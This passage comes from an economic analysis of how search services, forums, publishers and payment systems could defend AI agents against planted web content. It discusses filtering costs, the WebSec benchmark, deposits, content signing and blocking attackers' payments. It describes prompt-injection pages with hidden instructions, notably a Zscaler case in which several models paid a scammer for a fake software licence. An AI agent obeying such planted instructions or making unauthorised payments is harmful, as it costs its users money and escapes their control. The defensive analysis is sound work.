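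In the worked example, 10,000 agent runs on one topic cost the victims $3,000. If each run used ten searches at Firecrawl's price, the search service would take in $200. Even if all those customers left, the service would lose less than a tenth of what the victims lost. Checking the 40 pages once would cost 20 cents, which would be worthwhile for the service if it preserved 0.1% of that revenue. Rechecking them hourly for a month would cost $144, or 72% of the revenue.

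Screening the results of every search separately would be too expensive. At 0.26 cents per page with Gemini 3.8 Flash, checking seven or eight results costs about two cents, roughly ten times what Firecrawl charges for the search. But a service can store its verdict on a page and reuse it. If it used each verdict for 100 searches, screening would add about a tenth to the cost of a $2 plan. A service with many customers can afford this much more easily than a small one, at least on popular topics.

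Search services mostly compete on qualities other than filtering. Parallel (2026), which sells searches, compares six services using an independent test of 120 questions. The test scores accuracy, speed, cost per correct answer and how often the source supports the excerpt. Screening would make a service slower and more expensive, so it could drop in such a ranking even as it became safer. The source-support score doesn't detect a corrupt source, as with Sol Azteca. The accuracy score would reflect the harm only if the 120 questions included some that attackers target.

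### The WebSec benchmark

In a test published on 23 November 2026, AIR Research Lab took 4,719 searches that a coding agent might make and sent them to each of eight search services, including Firecrawl, Brave, Perplexity and You.com. According to Faisal (2026), in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*, all eight returned content already known to be malicious, in 0.8 to 2.2% of searches depending on the service.

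The searches concerned ordinary work such as fixing errors and choosing software packages. Together, the services returned more than 282,000 results, with 1,026 instances of malicious or risky content. Known malicious content appeared in 534 searches, or 1.4%. If an agent ran ten searches per task and each independently carried that risk, it would encounter such content in about 13% of tasks.

Some of the pages contained hidden instructions. Others imitated the names of popular software packages, or sat on abandoned but still high-ranking web addresses that an attacker had bought. One page, built to rank first in searches about cryptocurrency projects, led to a download linked to known malware campaigns.

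The most damaging detail for the services is that the content was already known to be malicious. Comparing a web address with a list of known threats costs far less than having a model read the page. If such a list existed when the services answered, they could have removed many of these results cheaply. The cost of checking alone does not easily explain why they returned them, which suggests that customers had not been demanding even basic filtering.

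However, exposure does not always lead to damage. The cryptocurrency page's download link was dead, and the researchers had to recover the malware from the Web Archive. As Faisal describes it, the benchmark counts what the services returned, not what an agent did next. Its searches were also less natural than the phrase "real coding queries" suggests, because AIR wrote them. AIR started with 8,684 recorded sessions of agents fixing software, kept the 850 with the most searching and wrote 50 plausible searches for each. That would make 42,500 searches, and Faisal does not explain how AIR arrived at 4,719.

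AIR also ranks the services with an index on which Firecrawl scored 21.59 and You.com 5.02. This fourfold gap overstates the difference in exposure, since the highest exposure rate (2.2%) was less than three times the lowest (0.8%). With 4,719 searches per service, those rates represent about 104 and 38 searches, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain. Chance could easily explain a difference of two or three tenths of a percentage point between neighbouring services.

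Nobody outside AIR can recalculate the index yet, because the searches and the scanner are not public. AIR also has a commercial interest in the result. Its parent company sells software that screens what enters an agent's context, as SiliconANGLE reports, and a marketplace of approved add-ons. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by one of its investors, praises the company for publicising a security hole and then releasing a product to close it. This interest gives AIR a reason to count generously, which is easier to do with "risky" pages than with known malicious ones. The figures may still be right, since security companies with products to sell find many real problems.

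Academic researchers with no such product found a similar weakness in the companies that write the final answer. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* tested seven commercial AI answer engines using three databases of dangerous websites, and found that they often gave out malicious links even when asked harmless questions.

### Answer engines and forums

An answer engine has more to lose than a search service because it gives the answer under its own name. If it sends users to malware, some will notice and blame it. It has much less incentive to filter when the antivirus program it recommends is merely worse than the best one. Users who never discover the mistake won't cancel their subscriptions over it, and the legal risk is small. This resembles Wilbur and Zhu's case of an advertiser that can't see how much fraud it is paying for, except that the advertiser at least knows how many sales it made.

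Google runs a search engine, generates AI answers and sells advertisements. A peptide seller who gets a free recommendation in an AI answer has less need to buy an advertisement beside it. Google therefore probably has a stronger commercial reason to stop covert promotion than it had to stop fake clicks on advertisements, which earned it money. In 2026 it extended its spam policy to cover the manipulation of AI answers, which fits that interest, although protecting the quality of the answers would be reason enough.

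The policy is easier to apply to a website than to a comment. Google can push an entire site down its rankings, which hurts a business that depends on search traffic but hardly matters to someone who set up the site last week. Reddit hosts millions of honest comments alongside the planted ones, and Google can't demote the site without demoting them all. It would have to judge individual threads or comments, or rely on Reddit to remove the planted ones.

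Reddit has reasons to filter out planted posts. It licenses its users' posts to AI companies, which will pay less if they stop trusting the text. In the Cornell Tech tests, OpenAI's research agent already cited almost no user-generated pages. But Reddit also earns money from the activity that planted posts create, and volunteers do much of the work of removing them. When the moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy, members lost a topic they wanted to discuss, while Reddit and the AI companies got most of the benefit of cleaner text.

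A small forum that doesn't license its content has even less reason to protect agents. Its moderators care about posts that annoy members, and a polite 13-word recommendation in an old thread doesn't annoy anyone.

Search engines and platforms have good reason to remove malware that customers can trace to them, and Google probably has good reason to fight covert advertising. Cheap search services and small forums have little reason to look for plausible false claims, which cost the most to check.

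### What an audit would have to measure

Companies often report how much abuse they removed. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* cites a headline saying that Google suspended 39 million advertisers and removed 5.5 billion ads in 2024. Such totals rise both when a gatekeeper filters better and when it attracts more abuse, so an auditor can't judge its filtering without knowing how much abuse got through.

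That requires a sample of actual agent searches, with extra ones on topics where manipulation is profitable, such as supplements and consumer products. WebSec covers only coding. The auditor would also need someone to investigate a sample of the pages by hand, to find false content that no threat list contains. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 pages would cost $16,900 at California's minimum wage. That is affordable when spread over millions of searches, but no single reader would pay for it.

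Planting test content would be cheaper because the auditor already knows that it is false. *SafeSearch* (2025) provides 300 public test cases that each add an unreliable website, written by a language model, to genuine search results. This avoids polluting the web, but it tests only the agent, because the false page is added after the search service has returned its results. The Fudan researchers tested the whole chain by publishing articles online. An auditor with access to a private copy of a search engine's index could instead insert false pages there and test the filter without misleading anyone.

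The tests would have to change regularly and stay secret until they were over. Otherwise, gatekeepers could learn to recognise them, just as fraudsters could learn from a published click filter. The auditor should also measure how long a false page stays in the results after somebody reports it, since an attacker may need it there for only a few days.

Ranking search services only by how many corrupt pages they let through would encourage them to remove too many honest ones. A service could score almost perfectly by returning only large, established websites. The audit therefore also has to include honest pages from new shops and small forums, and count how many the filter removes. In the earlier example of a filter that wrongly flagged 2% of clean pages, discarding every flagged page would remove 21 honest pages for each corrupt one.

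## Charging, bonding or identifying those who publish

Filters throw out honest pages because they cannot reliably identify corrupt ones. People who post false claims usually know that the claims are false. Several proposals try to use that knowledge by placing a burden on publishers, preferably a heavier one on those who lie.

### Paying to send

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that people who send email should spend computing time instead of money on each message. The sender's computer solves a puzzle that might take ten seconds, and the recipient's computer checks the answer in a hundredth of a second. In Hashcash, a well-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number. It keeps changing the number until a standard scrambling formula turns the combination into a result that starts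 with enough zeros. The answer is useless for any other recipient, so anyone who writes to a million people has to solve a million puzzles.

This would also burden bulk mail that people want, such as conference announcements. Dwork and Naor therefore added a central authority that would have a secret shortcut to the puzzles and send bulk mail for a fee. Recipients could also exempt their regular correspondents.

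Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each computer costs about $1 a day, and the spammer wants to earn another $1 from it. At 0.1 cents per email, the most that spammers had charged, each computer would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a 43-second puzzle would limit each computer to about that number.

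Many spammers use hijacked computers, which cost them almost nothing. Suppose they control a million of them, and the aim is to cut spam to 1% of the 25 billion legitimate emails sent each day. Each hijacked computer could then send only 250 emails a day, so the puzzle required for each email would have to take 346 seconds. The average legitimate user's computer sent about 60 emails a day, so it would spend nearly six hours a day solving puzzles.

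Many honest senders would be worse off than the average sender. In one day's records from a large British internet provider, 1.56% of customers sent more than four times the average, which is roughly the daily limit of 250 emails. Some people switch on their computers only shortly before they write, and 13% of customers would have exceeded the equivalent hourly limit of 11 emails. A firm that sends 1,000 invoices a day could not operate, while the spammers would still send 250 million messages. Laurie and Clayton had already exempted mailing lists, which made up about 40% of legitimate email. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

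Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* suggested demanding puzzles only for messages that a filter already suspects. That spares most honest senders if the filter is good. The statistical filters in the Cornell Tech tests rated genuine forum posts as more suspicious than planted ones, so they would have sent the puzzles to honest posters.

Puzzles would work no better for web content than for email. An email reaches one person, but thousands of agents can read the same comment, and its author would solve only one puzzle. On a computer that costs $1 a day, 346 seconds of work costs 0.4 cents, which is about 0.4% of the $1.08 per post that the Chinese vendor in the Fudan experiment charged. To wipe out the $250 profit in the worked example, the puzzle would have to occupy that computer for 250 days.

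A charge in money would have to be just as large, and few honest people would pay $250 to post a comment. Zhang and Zhang propose, among other remedies, a tax on only low-quality content, which would spare honest people. But somebody would first have to identify that content, and a platform that could do that could delete it instead. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that such measures might lead to censorship.

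### Deposits

A refundable deposit can cost honest publishers much less than a charge. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond" for email. The recipient names a sum that senders who aren't known contacts must deposit before a message gets through. After reading the message, the recipient returns or keeps the money, and need not give a reason.

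Spammers would lose most of their deposits and long-lost friends would lose very few, so a deposit of the same size would cost spammers much more on average. The sender, who knows what the message contains, has to decide whether sending it is worth risking the deposit.

Suppose a forum that agents read requires $520 for each post. The dishonest publisher below is the attacker from the worked example, and the other values are invented.

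| | Honest publisher | Dishonest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the deposit | $20 | $250 |
| Chance of losing the deposit | 2% | 50% |
| Expected loss | $10.40 | $260 |
| Expected result | $9.60 gain | $10 loss |

In general, let *G* be the dishonest publisher's profit and *x* the chance that this publisher loses the deposit, and let *H* and *y* be the same for the honest one. A deposit *D* keeps out the first and admits the second if

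*G* / *x* < *D* < *H* / *y*

Here any deposit between $500 and $1,000 works. But even a $500 deposit would deter honest people who gain less than $10 from a post, and most people who describe their antivirus program on a forum earn nothing from it.

The delay before the refund also matters. At 5% interest, holding a $520 deposit costs the publisher about $2 a month, which would use up the honest publisher's $9.60 within five months unless the deposit earned interest.

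Whether deposits work depends on how accurately someone can judge the posts. If one post in 1,000 is planted, then at the rates in the table honest publishers would lose about 40 deposits for each one lost by a dishonest publisher. If the best of the Cornell Tech filters were used to judge the posts, honest publishers would lose their deposits at least as often as dishonest ones. Honest publishers also earn less, so they would leave first.

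In email, the recipient is well placed to judge a message, because anyone who has just read one knows whether it was welcome. An agent that believed the invented restaurant Sol Azteca was real would return the deposit. Its user might look for the restaurant and complain, but a user who bought a slightly worse antivirus program would never find out.

The agent's maker has more evidence, but it should probably not be allowed to keep forfeited deposits. Loder and colleagues give reasons why email recipients would return many deposits, such as encouraging other good senders, but an agent with thousands of pages to choose from hardly needs any one publisher's goodwill. Loder and colleagues also discuss giving forfeited deposits to a charity or the government, so that recipients gain nothing from false accusations. Somebody would then have to pay for the judging separately. A deposit therefore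 makes each check more powerful but does not replace the shared checking that search services have had little reason to fund.

Deposits suit curl's maintainers better, since they read every vulnerability report and find out whether it was worth their time. But keeping the deposit whenever a report isn't a vulnerability would punish useful work. Anthropic's scanner produced 40 such reports, and most pointed to real problems. With a $36 deposit, roughly the cost of half an hour's review, the sender would have lost $1,440.

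John Levine, who writes about email policy, objected in *Attention Bonds* (2008) that putting money into email would attract new frauds. Fake banks could guarantee deposits they never meant to pay, and swindlers could trick people into writing to them and keep the money. A fake forum could trick people into posting and keep their deposits in the same way. Levine also estimated that if one email in a hundred carried a deposit, the system would have to handle about a thousand times as many payments as PayPal did then. There are far fewer forum posts than emails, so payment volume is less of a problem for forums. Levine preferred to establish who sent each message and let others track the sender's reputation.

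### Knowing who wrote it

A reputation works like a deposit, because an attacker who loses an account has to replace it. On X, a phone number for an account costs about $18 for six months. If an attack has an even chance of getting the account banned, the expected loss is $9, which would not deter an attack that earns $250. At those odds, the risk of a ban deters the attack only if the account is worth more than $500 to its owner. Long-established sellers may have accounts worth that much, but new sellers don't.

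Proof of personhood limits each person to one account, for instance by checking an identity document or scanning the body. It can do this without showing readers the person's name. It helps most where the outcome depends on how many people take part. Someone who needs ten votes to publish a note on X would have to recruit ten people instead of buying ten phone numbers. It helps less against planted comments, since one willing person can paste in whatever a model has written.

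Signed records attach the identity to the content itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or program records who or what made a file and how it was edited, then signs the record with a digital key. If someone later changes the protected parts of the file, the signature should no longer match.

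A valid signature shows where a file came from, but Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that a valid record "is not proof that the content is true" and that readers still have to decide whether they trust the signer. A peptide seller could correctly sign a fake testimonial. Readers would then know that it came from the seller, which would expose the covert advertising, but the seller would have no reason to sign.

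Unsigned content is hard to deal with because much of it is honest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots and most uploads remove provenance records, so a missing record means very little. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that removing the records would become unattractive only if readers treated every unsigned item as suspect. That approach would work if nearly everyone signed their content.

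Hardly anyone attaches C2PA records, which describe where a file came from, to what they publish. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news, reported in *C2PA content credentials* that 15 of the 6,845 images in its July 2026 sample (0.22%) carried one. Platforms ignore or delete many of the records they receive. The Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms, and none kept its record, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

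Audits of AI labels show some progress. In October 2025 the news outlet Indicator reported that it had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports Indicator's 2026 repeat of the test, in which LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Incompatible formats are part of the problem. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram seems to read one kind of label and LinkedIn another. The audits did not test deliberate evasion, and an attacker can remove the record or use a model that never adds one.

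Agents mostly read text, where signing is less developed. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that secure records for text worked only in formats such as PDF and Office files. The standard's current version, 2.4, also covers web pages and plain text. One method, described in PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, stores the record in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. A filter that deletes invisible characters to stop hidden instructions would also delete the signature.

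A signature can deter lying only if signers lose something when they are caught. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that every page for agents should carry a signed statement of how much human oversight it received, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (written entirely by people). They admit that a publisher could lie, but argue that the authorities could then revoke its key and readers would stop trusting everything it had signed.

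That threat is currently weak. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that C2PA does not require software that verifies signatures to check for revoked keys. After somebody used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the date and location shown for signed images without the tools detecting it. Better software could fix these faults, but it would not stop an attacker from signing up again under a new name.

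### Paying for sources worth reading

Agent makers could also make honest publishing more profitable. Readers of AI answers rarely visit the pages behind them. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* cites a 2025 Pew study in which people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link inside it only 1% of the time. Someone who spends a week testing antivirus programs therefore loses the visits that used to fund the work.

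In July 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched a private beta of Pay Per Crawl, a service that lets websites charge AI companies each time their software fetches a page (*Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)*, 2025). At first, publishers could set only one price for a whole site, so an article based on a week of testing cost the same as a press release. A year later Cloudflare began moving towards charging for how content is used, because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers. One partner, Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results. Another, You.com, lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content. Conroy, writing for Cloudflare, calls the arrangement an experiment.

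How much such payments would help depends on the price. A sample document in Bandara and colleagues' proposal lists a price of $2.50 per million tokens, or about 0.6 cents for an average page. A 40-hour week at California's minimum wage costs $676, so the antivirus tester would need about 108,000 paid readings to recover that amount. Two paid readings would cover the cost of a page written by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

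Paying websites for each page an agent reads can help finance an attack. If the attacker in the worked example owned the corrupted website and 6,000 agent runs paid to read it, those payments would cover $37.50 of the attacker's $50 cost. Paying websites for appearing in search results has the same weakness, because it rewards any page the search engine returns, including a corrupted one.

Payment works better when the buyer chooses its sources and can drop them. An agent maker might license a collection of newspapers, medical journals and product-testing sites. A publisher that earns $1,000 a month from such a contract, and expects it to last another year, could lose $12,000 if it prints a planted claim. The contract serves the same purpose as a large deposit, but the publisher doesn't have to put up money in advance. It does not cover comments that strangers leave on the publisher's site,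 unless the contract makes the publisher responsible for them.

Licensed pages cannot replace the open web cheaply. At 0.6 cents per page, reading 40 paid pages would cost 25 cents. The user in the worked example expects to lose 30 cents per run to false claims, so the paid pages would have to prevent more than five sixths of that loss to be worth buying for protection alone, though they might still be worth the money for better information.

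Bandara and colleagues also propose a "commissioned content economy", in which a person or organisation pays an AI agent to produce an article. The published article names who commissioned it, which agent wrote it and how much a person supervised the work. Other readers may pay the commissioner for access. They reason that AI systems will increasingly learn from one another's output, and that a human decision to pay for something shows that somebody thought it worth producing.

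Covert advertisers already meet that condition. When a peptide seller buys testimonials, a human has decided to pay for them, as was the case when researchers paid the Chinese vendor $14. The proposal would help if the tag reliably named the seller, but a dishonest seller could name somebody else. It might still encourage useful work commissioned by those with reputations to protect, such as a hospital that wants a reliable guide to drug interactions.

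Relying on paid sources favours large publishers. According to EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping*, the first to adopt Cloudflare's service included Condé Nast, TIME, the Associated Press and Fortune. Users could also end up with unequal protection. Bandara and colleagues want agents to inherit their users' subscriptions, so an agent whose user has none would read only free pages. Attackers will keep their pages free, since they want agents to read them.

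Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers goes to fetching pages that have not changed, and it plans to tell search companies which pages have changed. A shared checking service could use the same signal to recheck only edited pages.

### Newcomers, the poor and the anonymous

All of these requirements are hardest on people who publish rarely. If an account costs $18 to establish, someone who writes one comment pays $18 for it, while a vendor who posts 100 times before losing the account pays 18 cents per post. Levine pointed out that a two-dollar deposit would take a large part of the weekly spending money of someone writing from a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account to pay it from. Identity checks also silence people with good reasons to hide their names, such as an employee describing a supplement maker's faulty tests.

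Some burden on newcomers is unavoidable wherever identities are easy to create. If new accounts received full trust, every banned attacker would come back under a new one. Loder and colleagues cite earlier work showing that newcomers to such a system have to "pay their dues". CircleID reports that a computer that suddenly started sending mail had a more than 95% chance of sending spam, which gave email providers strong grounds for suspicion.

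Publishers could put their reputation at risk instead of money. A forum could let anyone publish to human readers but ask agents to look for a second source before relying on a new account. The account's owner could build up a record under a pseudonym, which would give them something to lose without revealing who they are. Deposits could apply only to sellers who list products for agents to buy, since these sellers earn money from each sale and can more easily afford them.

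This would leave most people free to write, but a newcomer's warning would reach agents later. The first person to report a supplement's side effect has no second source to cite, and the supplement's sellers can afford to buy an old account.

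## Cutting off the attacker's income

An attacker who gets past every filter still has to turn the planted text into money. If the text consists of false comments promoting a shop, a defender who wants to stop them has to find each one among thousands of honest comments. But the defender can learn which bank collects the shop's payments by placing a single order.

In the worked example, filtering lowers *e* × *s*, the chance that a run is exposed and the attack succeeds, while blocking payments lowers *v*, the attacker's earnings per success. The attack stops being profitable if defenders block more than five in six payments. Page checks would have to catch the same share of attacks to have this effect, but a bank can stop all of a shop's card sales at once.

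### Mapping the spam business

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the email to the delivered goods. They collected almost a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and studied those advertising drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. By then, most spammers worked on commission, advertising for 45 store programmes that took the payments and arranged delivery.

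The researchers tried to buy 120 products. Banks authorised 76 of the payments and completed 56, and 49 products arrived. The payment records showed that only 13 banks collected the money for the sellers.

| What the seller needs | Largest providers' share | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar had almost 40% | Often under $1 |
| Web hosting | One company had just over 10% | From about $30 a month |
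| Card payments | Three banks had over 95% | At least five days' wait, plus fees and lost deposits |

The 95% is a share of the spam, not of sales. It is also based on the assumption that all of a programme's websites used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases with two exceptions. Over the next four months, many programmes changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen.

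Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to a list of these banks. They thought investigators could use a few test purchases to update the list faster than sellers could find new banks.

### Why a lost bank account costs more than a lost web address

If a seller disappears and its customers dispute their payments, the seller's bank has to refund them. Banks therefore commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012, *Priceless*).

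Suppose a seller takes in $1 million a month and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days. The bank then holds about $600,000, and the seller can lose all of it if the bank closes the account over illegal sales. Five days without card payments would cost another $167,000 in sales. By comparison, replacing a blocked web address takes minutes and costs a few dollars at most.

The penalty is smaller for a smaller business. The attacker in the worked example takes in $300, so a bank would hold back only $30. But a seller that small could hardly afford its own card account in a high-risk trade. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) puts the upfront capital, fees and potential fines at $25,000 to $50,000 per account. Small sellers therefore depend on services such as PayPal, which can also close their accounts.

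### When brand owners complained

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online drug sales and counterfeit goods, and brand owners began to report sellers to the card networks. A brand owner would order its own product from a suspicious website. The card network would then trace the seller's bank and tell it to act or face a fine.

McCoy and colleagues followed 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes for two years and placed 429 successful orders. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints. All but a handful of the accounts that brand owners complained about disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened the next time someone tried to buy from a programme that had stopped using an account.

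| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly drove sellers to other banks rather than ending their sales. Software sellers seem to have suffered more. Complaints were made about 16 software accounts, and in six of those cases no later purchase succeeded. That is too few to rule out chance, but the sellers' own messages also suggest that the complaints hurt them. One wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", referring to the trade in pirated software. A programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another bank.

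One large software maker had complained about every software programme and then about each new account. The drug programmes had a larger and more profitable trade, and complaints against them were less thorough. McCoy and colleagues counted changes of bank rather than days without sales, but they describe how one drug programme, PharmCash, kept going. After complaints about two of its accounts in November 2011, PharmCash stopped using them within two months, which was unusually slow. It then opened two more at the same banks, apparently lost those after further complaints, and moved to two banks in China.

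### How the sellers adapted

Sellers tried to screen out test purchases. Fourteen drug programmes telephoned buyers to confirm orders, and some demanded a scan of a driving licence. This put off real customers too. An advertiser for one programme reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. A shop that made such demands today would probably also turn away most shopping agents.

Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, so two software programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products. Other programmes disguised their sales. Card payments carry a code for the type of business, and in 2010 almost 90% of the drug sales had the right one. By the last two months of the study, about 70% had a wrong one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. This is risky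 because many banks close such accounts as soon as they find out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

### Customers who would not switch to Bitcoin

Some sellers offered other ways to pay. The best evidence on whether customers use them comes from services that knock websites offline for a fee. Karami and colleagues reported the accounts of 23 such services to PayPal, which began suspending the accounts. The share of services able to take PayPal payments on a given day fell from 70–80% to about 10%, then varied between 10 and 30%, and seven of the services closed.

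Leaked records later showed the effect on the income of one service, vDOS. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), its PayPal income in August 2015 was $12,458 below the previous average of $28,523 a month, while its Bitcoin income rose by $6,360. Total revenue eventually fell from more than $42,000 a month to just over $20,000, and the number of attacks fell by about 40%.

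Bitcoin therefore replaced about half of the PayPal income lost that August. But *Undermining Cybercrime* found that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch, so other people probably provided much of the extra Bitcoin income.

vDOS had very low costs and could survive on half its revenue. It kept running until its takedown in September 2016, around the time of the arrest of two men accused of operating it. Some of its former customers may also have hired a rival, in which case the total number of attacks fell by less than the vDOS figures suggest.

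This result may not carry over to agents. People had to learn how to buy and send Bitcoin, and many didn't bother. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay with it as easily as with a card.

### How attacks on agents make money

Whether anyone can cut off an attacker's income depends on where it comes from.

| Source of income | Example | Who could stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to misled buyers | A fake vacuum cleaner shop | The shop's bank or payment service |
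| Direct transfers from agents | A fee for a fake software licence | A card company, if the agent paid by card |
| Fees for promoting real firms | The Chinese vendor's $1.08 posts | The vendor's payment service |
| Market manipulation | A false report of an executive's arrest | The attacker's broker |
| Political influence | False claims about a candidate | Usually nobody |

Of the attacker's sources of income, sales to misled buyers are the most like the spam business, and test purchases should work against them much as they did against spam. Test purchases could also expose vendors of planted posts. The Fudan researchers' $14 order was in effect a test purchase, and closing that vendor's payment account would disrupt all its customers' campaigns. This would not stop a firm that writes its own fake comments, because it pays no vendor.

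A broker knows who its customers are and holds their profits until they withdraw them. To withhold an attacker's profits, it would still have to connect a profitable trade with a false news item that somebody else published. Political attackers want votes or attention and may never collect any money, so a defender could at most interrupt their payments to vendors.

### A three-dollar licence

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company around the start of July 2026, describes an attempt to make agents pay a scammer directly. A web page posed as instructions for programming software, and its hidden text told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. Agents could pay by card through a link to the payment company Stripe, or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment,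 the page displayed a fake licence key.

Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could make payments without a spending limit, running it with 26 different models. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models paid. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026. Zscaler also checked the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet and found only payments larger than the page had requested, so there is no sign that a real agent made the cryptocurrency payment. The wallet would not show payments made through Stripe.

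Stripe could close the scammer's account, and a cardholder could dispute the charge, but no bank or card company can reverse an ether transfer. A cryptocurrency exchange might freeze the money when the attacker tried to convert it to dollars, but someone would first have to report the theft, and few people would do that for $3. Each $3 payment is 30 times the gain per success in the worked example, so 17 payments would cover the attacker's $50 cost.

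Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, suspects that the scammers chose small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Banker recommends that a person approve every payment. If each approval took 30 seconds, it would cost 14 cents at California's minimum wage, or about 5% of a $3 payment. But a programmer who has asked an agent to fix an error might well approve a plausible licence fee.

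### What payment systems offer

Financial technology companies are building cards that let an agent make a single purchase or spend a recurring budget, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). The article points out that an agent can stay within its limit and still exceed its authority. A $5 limit would still let an agent pay for the fake licence. A cap on an agent's total payments to sellers its user has never paid before would help more.

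Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenized versions of their users' cards (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). A token is a number that stands in for the real card number. Paying this way would keep purchases on a network that can trace a seller's bank and handle disputes. Mastercard has also launched an agent payment option with Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure provider (PYMNTS, *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments*, 2026). How easily a user could reverse one of those payments depends on how the money moves.

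Visa uses payment credentials to verify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). This can help a shop recognise a genuine agent, but a genuine agent can still pay a scammer, so the agent also needs to know whether the shop is genuine. Restricting a programming agent's card to software sellers would not have prevented the purchase of the fake licence, but a warning that the seller's account was a week old, or had already drawn several disputes, might have.

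Delayed settlement would give the buyer time to discover a fraud. Banks already delay paying some high-risk sellers 10% of their revenue. For an agent's first purchase from an unfamiliar seller, a payment company could hold the whole amount for a week or a month. If the licence key did nothing, the agent could cancel the payment. For an honest shop that sells a $200 vacuum cleaner, a 30-day delay would cost about 82 cents at 5% interest, although a small shop might also struggle to pay its suppliers in the meantime. Like a refund, a delay helps only users who notice that something is wrong.

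### Lawful sellers

Payment companies also turn away people who have done nothing wrong. McCoy and colleagues report that many banks refuse whole categories of business, such as online pharmacies and pornography. Companies that accept them may charge 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2%. It is also not always clear which sales are illegal. Levchenko and colleagues note that herbal products are largely unregulated, and that even the drugs and copies in their study may have been legal to sell where the banks were.

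Wrongly cutting off a shop's card payments would also do more damage than filtering out an honest comment. A shop that sells $20,000 of goods a month by card would lose more than $9,000 of sales in two weeks without card payments. A competitor could try to cause this by planting comments that praise the shop and then reporting it.

A test purchase can show that a shop delivers nothing or sells counterfeits, but not who wrote comments about the shop. Payment companies therefore have much better grounds to act against fake shops than against real shops that receive suspicious praise. If a company sells a lawful supplement and writes its own fake testimonials, its bank is unlikely to act unless somebody can prove that the company wrote them.
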